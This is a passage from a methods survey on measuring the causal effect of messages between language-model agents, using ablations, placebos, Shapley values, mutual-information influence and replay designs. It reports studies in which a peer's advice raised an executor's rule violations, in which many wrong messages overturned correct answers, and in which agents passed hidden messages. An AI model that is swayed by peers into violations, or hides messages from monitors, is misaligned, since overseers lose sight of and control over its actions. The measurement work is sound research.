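The best reply to this objection is to replace each message with a real one from another case. If the experimenter shuffles the messages within a batch so that none reaches its own case, both conditions contain the same messages and only their pairing with cases changes. Odd formatting or unusual numbers therefore cannot explain a difference. In C2C, another system tested by Cheng and colleagues, receivers scored about 23% with either the right or the wrong message and 6% with a blank message of zeros. Comparing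 the right message only with the blank one would have suggested that receivers were getting useful content.

A message from another case can mislead. In the test with made-up names, about 64% of the larger model's answers matched the list in the wrong message. Placebos written to be uninformative also have effects. Zhu's neutral text raised both violations and completed work compared with silence, perhaps because any message prompts an executor to act.

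Using several replacements helps with this problem. In Zhu's experiment, the real message increased violations compared with both silence and the placebo, so the direction of the effect does not depend on either being neutral. Changing a fact in the message avoids the need for a neutral message, since both versions are equally well formed and the experimenter predicts a different decision for each. This only works when the message contains a fact that should settle the decision, so it can't be used to test a vague warning or a confident tone. None of these methods gives a single correct size for the effect of content. The measured effect was 16.4 points against one alternative and 20.3 against another, and both are legitimate estimates.

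### Messages that overlap or depend on each other

Suppose two agents send the receiver the same fact, and either message is enough for the receiver to succeed. Deleting either one changes nothing because the other remains. An experimenter who deletes only one at a time will conclude that neither matters, even though the receiver fails when both are deleted.

The opposite can also happen. Meng and colleagues describe an arithmetic problem about bees for which two agents sent solutions with different mistakes. The receiver answered wrongly with either message alone but correctly with both. Deleting either message therefore removes the entire benefit, so adding the two effects would count that benefit twice.

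| Messages delivered | Either is enough | Both are necessary |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| Only the first | 1 | 0 |
| Only the second | 1 | 0 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |
| Effect of deleting one from the pair | 0 | 1 |
| Shapley value of each | 0.5 | 0.5 |

A common remedy is the Shapley value, a message's average contribution over every order in which the messages could be added. In *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), three agents give the same perfect answer, worth 14 points. Deleting any one of them has no effect, but the Shapley value gives each a third of the credit. *MeClear* (2026) proves the general case for harmful memories. If any one of $r$ memories is enough to cause a loss of $\Delta$, deleting one has no effect, but each has a Shapley value of $-\Delta/r$. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) includes a Shapley estimator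 in an open-source tool for replaying agent runs.

Shapley values stop redundant messages from looking useless, but they can hide how the messages interact. In the table, each message gets 0.5 whether either one alone is enough or both are necessary. With only two messages, reporting all four conditions is more informative. Ten messages have 1,024 combinations, so an experimenter has to sample them or decide which messages to remove as a group.

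Single deletions are often enough to find indispensable agents. Lu and colleagues found that they identified bottlenecks as effectively as methods that try many combinations, at between about half and a twelfth of the cost. Single deletions are least reliable when several agents make the same point. In experiments by Meng and colleagues, seven messages with different evidence for a wrong answer overturned 95% of initially correct answers, while seven copies of one message overturned 6%. Deleting one of the seven different messages would probably change very little, because the other six would still support the wrong answer. Removing all messages that make the same point would reveal their joint effect, but the experimenter has to recognize the overlap first, and no practical search guarantees finding every such group in a long conversation.

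### Beyond the recorded prefixes

An ablation measures the effects of messages that particular senders wrote in particular situations. As with the medical-exam revisions, a different mix of senders can change the average. Zhu's counts show by how much. Compared with neutral text, advice to act directly raised violations by 90.0 points (197 in 219), and advice to check first lowered them by 5.5 (39 in 713). If a share $p$ of messages recommends acting directly and the rest recommend checking, the average effect in points is roughly

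$$90.0\,p - 5.5\,(1 - p).$$

In the follow-up, $p$ was about 23%. If $p$ were about 6%, the harm and benefit would cancel, and below that the messages would make the executor safer. Reporting effects by type of message, as well as on average, lets readers adjust the results for another system. The adjustment assumes that new messages of each type have the same effects as the recorded ones, which is doubtful if the new sender gives better reasons or works on other kinds of task.

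Sampling prefixes from many tasks, models and stages of a run makes the result more general. The stage matters because how useful a piece of information is can depend on when it arrives. In *Hidden Messages Between Diffusion Language Model Agents*, a single exchange just before the answer gave 87.8% on the science questions, better than four earlier exchanges. On the table-lookup task, a single late exchange gave only 10.8%, while repeated exchanges gave 100%, because the agent with the table needed to know early which entry to find.

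Testing more prefixes would still not show what the agents would have done if they had never been able to communicate, because every prefix comes from a run with a channel. Earlier messages have already shaped the receiver's situation before it decides. Lorè and colleagues note that their replays follow fixed histories and do not regenerate the agents' behavior. To learn how the history would have changed, an experimenter has to let the agents continue after the intervention or run them without a channel from the start.

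## Measuring how far a message moves the receiver's choice probabilities

An ablation that records only the receiver's final choice can miss a real effect. Suppose a delivery agent takes route A with probability 0.95 after its partner's message and 0.55 without it. If the experimenter sets the model to give its most probable answer, the agent takes route A in both cases and the message seems to have no effect. If the model samples its answers at random, one run with the message and one without will end in different choices 45.5% of the time. But an agent that ignores messages and takes route A with probability 0.75 would also choose differently in two runs 37.5% of the time. One pair of runs can hardly distinguish this agent from the first, whose probability of taking route A rises by 40 percentage points with the message.

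A language model scores every possible next token before it picks one, so anyone who runs an open model can read the probabilities once instead of estimating them from many sampled runs. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025) had agents choose from a fixed set of names and give their choice at a known position in the answer, then converted the scores of the allowed names into probabilities that add up to one.

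This method discards the probability of every other answer, so it would miss a message that made the model refuse to choose. When a model reasons before answering, the reasoning has usually settled the choice by the time the model reaches its answer, so the probability at that point is close to 0 or 1. The experimenter therefore has to let the model reason several times and average the results.

### The calculation within one situation

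Lowe and colleagues designed a metric called the causal influence of communication to measure listening from these probabilities. Its one-step version considers only the receiver's next action.

1. Generate a situation and fix everything the receiver observes apart from the message.
2. For each possible message $m$, find the probability $p(m)$ that the sender would send it in this situation.
3. Give the receiver each message in turn, whatever the sender actually said, and read the probability $p(a \mid m)$ of every action $a$.
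4. Average over the messages to get the receiver's overall probability of each action, $p(a) = \sum_m p(m)\,p(a \mid m)$.
5. Compute the mutual information between message and action within this situation:

$$I = \sum_m p(m) \sum_a p(a \mid m)\,\log\frac{p(a \mid m)}{p(a)}.$$

6. Repeat for many situations and average the results.

Suppose the receiver takes route A with probability 0.9 after the message "A" and 0.2 after "B", and the sender is equally likely to send either. The receiver's overall probability of taking route A is 0.55. The inner sum for each message is

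$$\text{“A”:}\quad 0.9\log_2\tfrac{0.9}{0.55} + 0.1\log_2\tfrac{0.1}{0.45} \approx 0.42,$$

$$\text{“B”:}\quad 0.2\log_2\tfrac{0.2}{0.55} + 0.8\log_2\tfrac{0.8}{0.45} \approx 0.37.$$

Their average is about 0.40 bits. A receiver that ignored the message would score 0, and one that always obeyed it would score 1. (Natural logarithms give the same quantity in nats, and one bit is about 0.69 nats.)

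As in any ablation, everything else that could affect the action must stay fixed when the message changes. This was easy for Lowe and colleagues because their main games had no history. A language-model agent's action can also depend on the text that precedes the message, so that text must be identical in every condition.

### Why pooling situations can hide listening

Suppose the sender's message names the route it will take. The agents do better on the same route when traffic is light and on different routes when it is heavy. The receiver can see the traffic, so it takes the sender's route in light traffic and a different one in heavy traffic.

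| Situation | Chance of route A after "A" | Chance of route A after "B" | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light traffic | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.40 bits |
| Heavy traffic | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.40 bits |
| Both pooled, equally common | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

The message strongly affects the receiver in both kinds of traffic, but the pooled data show no connection between message and action. An older measure, instantaneous coordination, can miss this kind of effect because it also pools episodes. It counts how often each message from one agent occurs with each action by the other, then computes the mutual information from those totals. Lowe and colleagues found that it was the only measure in their survey designed to detect listening. Their counterexample is a truthful sender in a game with random payoffs, where the receiver's best reply to the same message keeps changing.

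Pooling can also make a receiver appear to listen when it does not. When both delivery agents read the same forecast and floods are equally common on the two routes, the sender's announcement always matches the receiver's choice, so instantaneous coordination reaches its maximum of one bit. With the forecast held fixed, changing the announcement does not change the receiver's choice, so the causal influence is zero. Lowe and colleagues list instantaneous coordination as sufficient evidence of listening, but this example shows that it is not sufficient when the agents share information.

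### How little the trained agents listened

Lowe and colleagues calculated the causal influence for their ordinary trained agents over 1,000 test games of each size. The last column gives the share of games in which the influence was less than 2% above the minimum.

| Game | Possible messages | Minimum | Average | Games near the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2×2 | 4 | 1.386 | 1.408 | 89.3% |
| 4×4 | 6 | 1.792 | 1.797 | 97.9% |
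| 8×8 | 10 | 2.303 | 2.303 | 99.9% |

The value 1.408 does not necessarily show a large influence, even though it exceeds 0.69 nats, the maximum mutual information between a message and a choice of two actions. Lowe and colleagues describe the minimum as the value when changing the message has no effect. Each minimum they report is the natural logarithm of the number of messages, but their published formula would give zero. Neither the paper nor its appendix explains the difference. One possible explanation, which is only a guess, is that they averaged $p(a, m)$ over the messages in step 4 instead of summing it, which would add exactly this logarithm to every result.

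If the offset is a constant, the influence in the 2×2 games averaged only $1.408 - 1.386 = 0.022$ nats, about 3% of the maximum. This agrees with the scrambled-message experiment. However, a receiver could choose one action 61% of the time after half of the messages and 39% after the other half and still fall within the 2% margin. Receivers could also have really listened in a few games despite the low average. If all the influence came from the 10.7% of games outside the margin, it would average about 0.2 nats in those games, or 30% of the maximum.

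Inspecting the receiver's network is less informative. If every weight on the message input is zero, the message cannot affect the agent, but large weights don't guarantee influence. In these agents, the message weights were about as large as the payoff weights, even though the messages had almost no influence.

### Rewarding agents for influence

*Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues, 2018) used a similar calculation to train agents. The agents collected apples in two games, Cleanup and Harvest, in which selfish behavior benefits an agent in the short term but leaves everyone worse off. At each step an agent could send one symbol, which the others saw at the next step. The sender earned a bonus based on how far its symbol moved each listener's action probabilities from their average over the symbols it might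 have sent. In the route example, that bonus would be 0.42 bits for "A" and 0.37 bits for "B", and its average over the messages sent is the mutual information.

An agent rewarded for influencing others might learn to manipulate them. To guard against this, Jaques and colleagues trained the part of each network that chose actions on the game's reward alone. A listener therefore had no reason to respond to a symbol unless responding helped it collect apples. Agents trained this way learned faster and collected more reward as a group for most of training than agents whose messages were trained only on the game's reward. In Cleanup, the best setting trained the part of the network that chose messages without any game reward.

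The gain in group reward is stronger evidence than the agents' high influence, because the agents were rewarded for influence and successful training should raise it. Jaques and colleagues also found that the agents most influenced by messages tended to earn more themselves. Over 100 combinations of training settings and random seeds, the correlation was 0.67 in Cleanup and 0.34 in Harvest. They take this as evidence that the messages carried useful information. But settings that trained agents well could have improved both their listening and their apple collecting, so the correlation alone does not show that listening caused the higher reward.

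Influence was also concentrated in a few moments, with an agent's influence exceeding its own average in fewer than 10% of time steps. Instantaneous coordination was high only when the analysis was restricted to those moments, and some association is expected there because the researchers had selected the moments for their influence. An average over a whole run can hide this pattern. If a message carries 0.40 bits of influence in one step out of ten and none in the others, the average is 0.04 bits. It is therefore worth reporting how influence varies across situations as well as its mean.

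Agents can influence one another without a message channel. In an earlier experiment in the same study, one agent learned to move only when pursuing an apple. When it set off toward an apple outside another agent's view, its movement revealed the apple's presence and changed the other agent's action probabilities. Deleting messages would not remove this kind of influence.

### Does influence run both ways?

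In a conversation, one agent may influence the other without being influenced in return. *Miss Tools and Mr Fruit* (Bouchacourt and Baroni, 2019) measured influence in each direction separately. One agent saw a fruit and the other saw two tools. They took turns sending one of ten symbols until either agent picked a tool, and both earned a reward if it was the better tool for the fruit.

Their measure, Message Effect, compares the listener's behavior after the actual message with its average behavior over alternative messages. If $z$ is what the listener does next, $m$ the actual message and $\tilde{p}(m')$ the experimenter's chosen probability for each alternative, then

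$$\text{ME} = \sum_z p(z \mid m)\,\log\frac{p(z \mid m)}{\tilde{p}(z)}, \qquad \tilde{p}(z) = \sum_{m'} p(z \mid m')\,\tilde{p}(m').$$

This is the comparison Jaques and colleagues used, except that Bouchacourt and Baroni treated all ten symbols as equally likely instead of weighting each by how likely the sender was to send it. They counted a game as bilateral communication if at least one message in each direction had an effect above 0.1.

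| | Channel blocked | Channel open |
|---|---|---|
| Better tool chosen, agents without memory | 84.8% | 96.9% |
| Games with bilateral communication, without memory | 1.4% | 88% |
| Better tool chosen, agents with memory | 88.5% | 97.4% |
| Games with bilateral communication, with memory | 3.8% | 78% |

Opening the channel improved performance and let each agent influence the other. The agent with the fruit had more influence, probably because the agent with the tools usually made the final choice and needed to know about the fruit.

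The blocked condition provides a baseline. Those agents always received the same dummy symbol, so any effect of replacing it was a reaction to an unfamiliar input. Even so, the effect on the tool holder averaged 0.13, above the threshold of 0.1. With the channel open it averaged 5.0, so the main result does not depend on the exact threshold. But a threshold of 0.1 would be a poor test of influence in one direction alone.

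The listener's behavior $z$ includes both its next symbol and its decision to pick a tool or continue. Two agents that only echoed each other's symbols would therefore count as communicating in both directions, even if neither changed its choice of tool. A study of decisions should compute the effect on the decision separately from the effect on the next symbol.

Agents with memory also communicated without using the symbols. For example, an agent holding the tools might continue past its turn only if one of them had a round end, so its partner could infer something about the tools from its choice to continue. Message Effect is designed to exclude this kind of communication, because it holds the choice to continue fixed and changes only the symbol.

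### When the model hides its probabilities

Companies that host models do not always provide token probabilities. *mini-psych-agent* (2026) had saved its agents' actions but not the probabilities behind them, so it resubmitted each saved request with the same context and settings to obtain them. This was impossible for GPT-5.6 Luna because the interface returned no probabilities. For a DeepSeek model, the paper used a dated snapshot of the same version from another provider, which is a reasonable substitute only if both providers run the model in the same way.

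Another way to estimate choice probabilities is to ask the same question many times and count the answers. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) tested this on an open model whose true probabilities were available. Across many text openings, the correlation between estimated and true values was 0.71 with one sample per opening, 0.85 with four and 0.92 with sixteen. That is good enough to rank many cases, but a single estimate may still be far off, since even with sixteen samples, an estimate of a true 50% probability has a standard error of 12.5 percentage points.

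*Peer Influence across Heterogeneous AI Models* (Laustsen, Petersen and colleagues, 2026) measured persuasion among seven open models, using ten samples per condition. A "judge" model classified a short text, then reconsidered after seeing a peer's opposite answer and explanation. The influence score was the rise in the probability of the peer's answer, and it exceeded 0.5 for most pairs of models. In a sarcasm test, Gemma 27B gave the same label in all ten samples for 97.9% of texts, yet its average influence score as a judge was 0.89 out of a maximum of 1. Experimenters therefore should not assume that a receiver with near-certain choices is hard to influence.

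Some judges moved away from the peer's answer instead. Laustsen and colleagues averaged these "backfiring" shifts separately, because positive and negative shifts could otherwise cancel out. However, separating shifts by sign makes random variation look like influence. Suppose a judge ignores its peer and picks either label with probability 0.5. With ten samples before and ten after, the two observed frequencies will differ by about 18 points on average. The signed average over many texts will be near zero, but the average of the positive shifts alone will be well above zero. This problem matters most for pairs of identical models, because the researchers could construct disagreements only from texts on which the model's own answers varied.

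#### Why small samples exaggerate mutual information

Mutual information has the same problem because it can never be negative. If a receiver ignores its messages and takes route A half the time, then in ten replays after each of two messages, it might take route A six times after "A" and four times after "B". The estimated mutual information would be 0.02 nats, although the true value is zero.

Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Trace Is the State*, give an approximate formula for this bias when the outcome has two possible values. With $n$ alternative messages and $C$ replays in total,

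$$E[\hat{I}] - I \approx \frac{n-1}{2C}.$$

For two messages and 20 replays, the bias is $1/40 = 0.025$ nats, about the same as the average influence in Lowe and colleagues' 2×2 games. They could measure such a small value because they read the probabilities directly, but someone estimating it from 20 replays could not distinguish it from zero.

Spreading the same 20 replays over more messages increases the bias. With ten messages and two replays each, the formula gives 0.225 nats, but the approximation is poor with so few replays per message. For a receiver that splits evenly between two actions, the true bias is about 0.32 nats, almost half the maximum. It is better to test a few messages many times than many messages once or twice.

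#### A permutation baseline

Shuffling the data shows how large an estimate chance alone would produce. The experimenter keeps the receiver's recorded choices for one situation, randomly reassigns the message labels among them and recomputes the mutual information. After many repetitions, the average shuffled value estimates the bias, and the share of shuffled values that equal or exceed the original estimates how often chance would produce a result at least that large.

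Suppose the receiver takes route A in nine of ten replays after the message "A" and in two of ten after "B". The estimate is 0.40 bits, or 0.28 nats. Only about one in 180 shuffles of the message labels gives a value at least that large, so the result is unlikely to be due to chance. The labels must be shuffled within each situation, because shuffling them across situations would mix the message's effect with differences in the receiver's circumstances.

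Zhang and Emu used a related check when they applied causal influence to internal vectors. They reran identical inputs to see how much the measured probabilities varied on their own, then compared each influence with that variation.

### Choosing the outcome and the alternatives

The measured influence depends on what the experimenter counts as a response. Chen and colleagues point out that influence on success or failure cannot exceed influence on the full response if success depends only on that response. A measure based on success will miss a message that changes one wrong answer into another. Counting every difference in wording, however, can overstate the influence on decisions. A model that always gives its most probable answer may respond to ten messages with ten different sentences, and so reach the maximum influence of $\log 10$, while choosing route A every time. For questions about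 decisions, the action itself is usually the right outcome to measure.

The size of a message's influence on the action does not show whether the message helped. A receiver that took route A with probability 0.2 after "A" and 0.9 after "B" would usually do the opposite of what it was told, but the mutual information would still be 0.40 bits. Reporting the change in each action's probability alongside the mutual information shows the direction of the influence. In Laustsen and colleagues' experiments, contact with a peer mainly improved performance on harder tasks, and performance generally declined on the easiest task, judging whether a text was positive or negative. Zhang and Emu likewise found in their audit that large shifts in probability need not change accuracy.

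The probabilities assigned to the alternative messages can matter just as much. Bouchacourt and Baroni imagine a sender that almost always says "u" and a listener that repeats whatever it hears. If the sender says "v" only 1% of the time, the mutual information is just 0.08 bits. If the experimenter makes "u" and "v" equally likely, it is one bit, although the listener is equally responsive in both cases. The first value measures how much the sender's messages vary the listener's behavior in practice, while the second measures how much the listener would respond if the messages varied more.

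Bouchacourt and Baroni's results show that the size of Message Effect can depend heavily on how the alternative messages are chosen. If the alternatives include all ten symbols equally, Message Effect cannot exceed $\log 10$, or 2.3 nats, because the actual message makes up a tenth of the average. Their reported value of 5.0 is more than twice that, probably because they drew ten alternatives at random. Such a draw omits the actual message about 35% of the time, and the measure then has no upper limit.

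Nobody can test every possible message in English, so studies of language models must choose which alternatives to test. Lowe and colleagues suggest sampling them from the sender, and Chen and colleagues did this with language-model teams by having the same agent write several messages from the same point in a run. These alternatives are realistic, but they may be nearly identical. For example, the delivery agent that always announces the route favored by the forecast would produce "A" every time, so its measured influence would be zero. Adding "B" by hand, with equal weight, would raise the measured influence to one bit for a receiver that obeys every announcement.

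## Following the effect through a longer interaction

Suppose two agents play ten rounds of a game in which each can cooperate or defect, and after the first round each copies what its partner did in the previous round. The sender cooperates in round one. The receiver would defect, but a message from the sender persuades it to cooperate, and both then cooperate until the end. Without that message, the receiver defects in round one. In round two the sender copies the defection while the receiver copies the cooperation, and they continue to alternate for the rest of the game. Each agent therefore defects five times, so the message changes ten of the twenty actions.

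Replaying round seven without the message that arrived just before it will show no effect, because the receiver bases its action only on its partner's last move. The same is true of every message after the first. Deleting the first message changes the receiver's action in round one, but a test that measures only that action misses the nine others that changed.

### Fixed and regenerated histories

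How much of the effect a test can detect depends on how much of the run the experimenter lets happen again.

| Design | Kept as recorded | Run afresh | Effect estimated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed-history replay | Everything before the decision except the message | One decision | Direct effect on that decision |
| Partly regenerated replay | One side's later messages | The other side's later replies | Effect that does not rely on the first side reacting |
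| Regenerated replay | Everything before the message | Everything after it | Total effect of the message |
| Channel comparison | The starting configuration | The whole run | Total effect of having a channel |

A developer investigating why an agent approved a bad payment needs the direct effect, which is whether the agent would have approved it without the message, given everything else it had seen. Someone deciding whether to block such messages needs the total effect, because a message that causes a mistake may also prompt a correction two rounds later. Fixed-history replay takes less computation and gives less variable estimates, since regenerated runs diverge for reasons unrelated to the message.

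The direct effect of the latest message is one part of the difference between runs with and without a channel. Let $Y(m, h)$ be the decision after the latest message $m$ and an earlier history $h$, and let $h_1$ and $h_0$ be histories from runs with and without the channel. Then

$$Y(m, h_1) - Y(\varnothing, h_0) = \bigl[Y(m, h_1) - Y(\varnothing, h_1)\bigr] + \bigl[Y(\varnothing, h_1) - Y(\varnothing, h_0)\bigr].$$

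The first bracket is the direct effect of the latest message. The second is the effect of the different history on a receiver that gets no current message. Pearl proved the general form of this identity. In round seven of the copying game, with cooperation counted as 1, the first bracket is 0 and the second is 1. An experimenter can estimate both by recording histories from the two kinds of run and replaying decisions on each. The message is also worth testing on $h_0$, because it may work only after certain histories.

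*Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (2024) divides a total effect into a part that passes through the agents' later actions and a part that passes through later changes in the environment. This division would help an experimenter who suspects that a message mattered because it led an agent to alter a shared file.

Measuring the total effect requires regenerating the run, because replaying the recorded history cannot show how later steps would have changed. *The Replay Gap* (Gonuguntla, 2026) compared recorded runs of coding agents with live branches in which another model took over partway. When a larger model took over early, the new run matched the recording for only about 3% of the remaining steps before diverging. Swapping the model is a bigger change than editing a message, so this figure does not estimate how soon a run would diverge after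 a message edit. But even when the original model continued from the same point, the match lasted for only 27% of the remaining steps, so much of the divergence was not caused by the swap.

The partly regenerated design suits conversations in which one side is hard to simulate. In *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) replaced one of a model's earlier replies with the word "Acknowledged". The model then generated its later replies again, while the user's messages stayed as recorded. The result therefore omits any change in how the user would have responded, and a recorded message may refer to a reply that no longer exists.

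### Ten rounds with and without cheap talk

Lorè and colleagues used whole-run comparisons and fixed-history replays on the same agents. They paired each of four small open models with a copy of itself in four games: the Prisoner's Dilemma, Stag Hunt, Harmony, and Snowdrift, in which the best reply is always the opposite of the partner's action. The prompts framed each game in six ways, such as a business rivalry or a friendship. For each combination of model, game, and framing, 100 pairs played ten rounds with one-sentence messages and another 100 played ten rounds without messages, for a total of 19,200 pairings.

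The outcome was how often an agent switched actions from one round to the next. An agent that chose A with probability $p$ in every round, regardless of earlier rounds, would switch with probability $2p(1-p)$, which is never more than 50%. A higher rate means the agent's choices depend on earlier ones. Average behavior can hide this dependence. *Communication Enhances LLMs’ Stability in Strategic Thinking*, an earlier study by the same researchers, measured how smoothly average cooperation changed over time. By that measure, a population looks perfectly steady if half the agents alternate A-B and the other half B-A.

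Messages cut the average switching rate from 63.8% to 18.9%. After correction for the number of tests, 71 of the 96 combinations of model, game and framing were reliably more stable with messages, and five were less stable.

| Model | Switching without messages | Switching with messages | More stable, of 24 | Less stable, of 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 94.4% | 11.3% | 24 | 0 |
| Granite 3.3 8B | 91.7% | 18.2% | 24 | 0 |
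| Gemma 2 9B | 32.0% | 17.5% | 13 | 3 |
| Falcon 3 7B | 37.0% | 28.6% | 10 | 2 |

Qwen and Granite account for about 39 of the 44.9 points in the average reduction. For Gemma and Falcon, the reduction averages 11.4 points and is reliable in fewer than half of the combinations. All five reversals occurred when the prompt described the partner as a friend or a colleague.

Average earnings rose in all four games, by 0.40 to 1.04 points per agent per round. Stability alone does not show that agents play well, since an agent can stick to a bad action.

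The reason messages had this effect is less clear. Without them, most Qwen and Granite agents alternated between A and B in every round. Most of the pairs that alternated perfectly in Harmony moved in step, both choosing A and then both choosing B. Mutual copying cannot explain this, because two agents that copy each other either settle on one action or alternate out of step, as in the opening example. Lorè and colleagues point out that a habit of not repeating the last action would fit the pattern, but they didn't test for it. If that habit is the cause, messages might stabilize play because each agent writes a sentence between one letter and the next, whether or not anyone reads it. Having agents write messages that nobody receives would test this.

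Agents with a channel also had a long extra passage in their system prompts, with warnings to evaluate messages critically and instructions not to disclose their choice of action. The 44.9 points are therefore the combined effect of the channel and this passage.

### Seven versions of the latest message

To isolate the latest message, Lorè and colleagues took 20 of the recorded runs with messages from each combination and reran all 38,400 action choices. They kept the earlier history fixed, changed only the text just before the choice, and read the probability $p_t$ that the agent would choose A in round $t$. The expected switching between two rounds is then

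$$p_t(1-p_{t+1}) + (1-p_t)\,p_{t+1} = (p_{t+1}-p_t)^2 + p_t(1-p_t) + p_{t+1}(1-p_{t+1}).$$

The squared term measures drift, the change in the agent's preference from one round to the next. The other two terms measure uncertainty, which makes an agent switch by chance even if its preference stays the same. If the probability of A goes from 0.9 to 0.6, expected switching is 42%, of which 9 percentage points are drift and 33 are uncertainty.

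The table shows how much each text reduced expected switching compared with no message, in percentage points. A negative number means that the text increased expected switching.

| Text shown before the choice | Qwen | Falcon | Gemma | Granite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partner's real message | 12.9 | 4.4 | −0.4 | −0.8 |
| Agent's own message, shown as the partner's | 13.1 | 5.4 | −0.2 | 0.3 |
| Partner's message, shown as the agent's own | 4.4 | 1.3 | −0.5 | −2.1 |
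| Agent's own message, shown as its own | 4.7 | 1.6 | −0.3 | −0.1 |
| Irrelevant text, labeled as unrelated | 7.4 | 4.8 | −0.6 | 2.4 |
| Irrelevant text, shown as the partner's message | −8.2 | −0.5 | −6.4 | −10.9 |
| No message | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

For Qwen, both content and apparent source matter. Its partner's exact words reduced expected switching by 12.9 points when they were attributed to the partner, but by only 4.4 when they were attributed to Qwen. A message Qwen had written itself reduced it just as much as the partner's real message when it appeared to come from the partner. The two players were copies of one model and may have written similar sentences, so this does not show that Qwen would respond equally to any plausible message.

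The irrelevant text consisted of four facts, beginning with "The sky is blue." It raised expected switching in every model when presented as a message from the partner, though only by half a point in Falcon. When the same words were labeled as unrelated, Qwen instead became more stable. One possible reason for the difference is that a partner who starts reciting facts mid-game seems confused or unwilling to coordinate, but the experiment does not test this.

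Many experimenters would choose this text as a placebo because it has the format of a real message but no relevant content. For Granite, the real message has almost no effect compared with no message. It appears to stabilize decisions by 10.2 points compared with the placebo, almost entirely because the placebo destabilizes them.

### Why Granite stabilized

Granite's switching fell by 73.5 points over whole runs, although its latest message had almost no immediate effect. By the earlier identity, the different history (the second bracket) should account for nearly all of this drop. This is approximate because the replays used a subset of the runs and calculated switching from probabilities instead of counting actual switches.

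The real message affected Granite in two ways that canceled out. It made the model's choice in each round more certain, but it also made the model's preference move more between rounds.

Another replay experiment found much larger reactions. Lorè and colleagues told each agent that its partner had just chosen A or B, then showed it one of two standard messages. In one, the partner said it would pursue the mutually beneficial outcome, and in the other, it said it would put its own score first. The table shows how many points the selfish message added to expected switching, compared with the cooperative one.

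| Model | After the partner chose A | After the partner chose B |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 3.2 | −3.6 |
| Falcon | 39.8 | −0.8 |
| Gemma | 11.9 | −24.3 |
| Granite | 19.9 | −12.7 |

For Granite, the selfish message was destabilizing after history A and stabilizing after history B. The difference averages only 3.6 points across the two histories, so pooling them would hide most of Granite's response. The experimenters created these histories by overwriting the last round's result without changing the earlier ones, so some agents may have faced records that would rarely arise in real play.

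The replays do not show which part of the history steadied Granite. The agent's own past statements could also have contributed. Regenerating whole runs with only the first message removed would show whether an early message is enough to steady it. Replaying Granite's choices on histories from silent runs, with and without a message added, would show whether a message can stop the alternation once it has begun.

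In a final experiment, Lorè and colleagues regenerated whole runs, but they altered the model's internal activations instead of its messages. For Qwen and Falcon in the Prisoner's Dilemma, they found the direction in which each model's activations differed between cooperative and selfish messages. They then removed the component along that direction whenever the model chose an action. At layer 22 of 28, this raised Qwen's switching from 6% to 70%. They did not compare this with removing a random component, so other removals might have been just as disruptive. The two kinds of message also favored different actions, so the component may represent a preference for A or B more than the meaning of the message. The experiment shows that stable play depends on this component, but not that messages stabilize play through it.

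### How often decisions change when nothing does

Because agents choose partly at random, even an unaltered replay can end differently. A resampled control measures this variation by restarting the run from the same point with the original message in place.

*Language as Trait, Politeness as Strategy* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used such a control to test whether the style of a message affects other agents. Seven language-model agents played Werewolf, a game in which villagers try to identify and vote out two hidden werewolves. After recording 30 games, the researchers returned to the start of each day, reworded what one player said, and reran the discussion, the vote and the night's actions. They repeated this for each surviving player. An automatic check rejected any rewording that changed the claim, its target or the reasons given.

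The researchers varied how simple or rich the language was in 1,445 of the 4,335 replays, and varied politeness in the other 2,890. The table covers the first set and shows how often the other players' votes differed from those in the recorded game.

| What the speaker said | Votes that differed from the recorded game |
|---|---|
| Original words (resampled control) | 14.2% |
| Paraphrase in similar language | 12.1% |
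| Simpler language | 16.3% |
| Richer language | 16.0% |

About one vote in six changed when a player's language was simplified, but 14.2% of votes changed in the control, where the words stayed the same. The difference is 2.1 points, with an interval from −0.7 to 4.8, so simplifying the language may have had no effect. Without the control, all of the changed votes could have been attributed to the simpler language, and perhaps to a bias against plain speakers. Simpler and richer language each changed about 4 points more votes than the similar paraphrase did, but part of that gap exists because the paraphrase changed fewer votes than the control. No effect on votes or night actions remained statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons.

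The politeness replays led to the same conclusion. The control changed 16.0% of votes, and none of the four politeness settings differed from it by more than 1.4 percentage points. The findings on trust are firmer than those on votes, where an effect of several percentage points remains possible. Players rated one another's reliability from 1 to 10, and the intervals for every change in language level lie within 0.03 points of zero, so any effect on these ratings within a day is too small to matter. Each replay covered only one day, so the study could not detect a bias that builds up over a whole game.

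The control has to branch at the same point as the altered runs. Li, Liu and colleagues stored every model response from before the speaker's first reworded statement and reused these responses in both conditions. If they had regenerated the morning for the control but branched the altered runs in the afternoon, the extra variation in the control could have hidden a real effect.

Comparing rates of change has a weakness of its own. Suppose a player votes for a certain target with probability $p$ after the original words and $q$ after the new ones, and otherwise votes for one other player. The chance that a replayed vote differs from the recorded vote is $2p(1-p)$ in the control and $p(1-q) + (1-p)q$ with the new words. The difference is

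$$(q-p)(1-2p).$$

If $p$ is 0.5, this is zero whatever the value of $q$. A rewording that raised the chance of a vote from 50% to nearly 100% would leave the rate of change at exactly 50%. If $p$ is 0.6 and $q$ is 0.9, the rate falls from 48% to 42%, so the rewording appears to have less effect than leaving the words unchanged. Comparing the votes themselves is therefore better, for example by counting how many the speaker received. Li, Liu and colleagues did this in an exploratory analysis and found that speakers with simpler language received 0.09 more votes a day than those with the similar paraphrase, against an average of about one. That difference is too uncertain to establish a bias.

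A control is still needed when a model always chooses its most probable next token. In Gonuguntla's experiments with that setting, 50% to 96% of branches that continued with the same model still departed from the recorded run. The rate was much higher for one model than for the other, possibly because the two ran in different numerical formats. Almost all branches with a swapped model departed too, so the share that departed is a poor measure of the swap's effect. The timing is more informative. After an early switch to the smaller model, 77% of branches differed at the first action, compared with 6% of controls.

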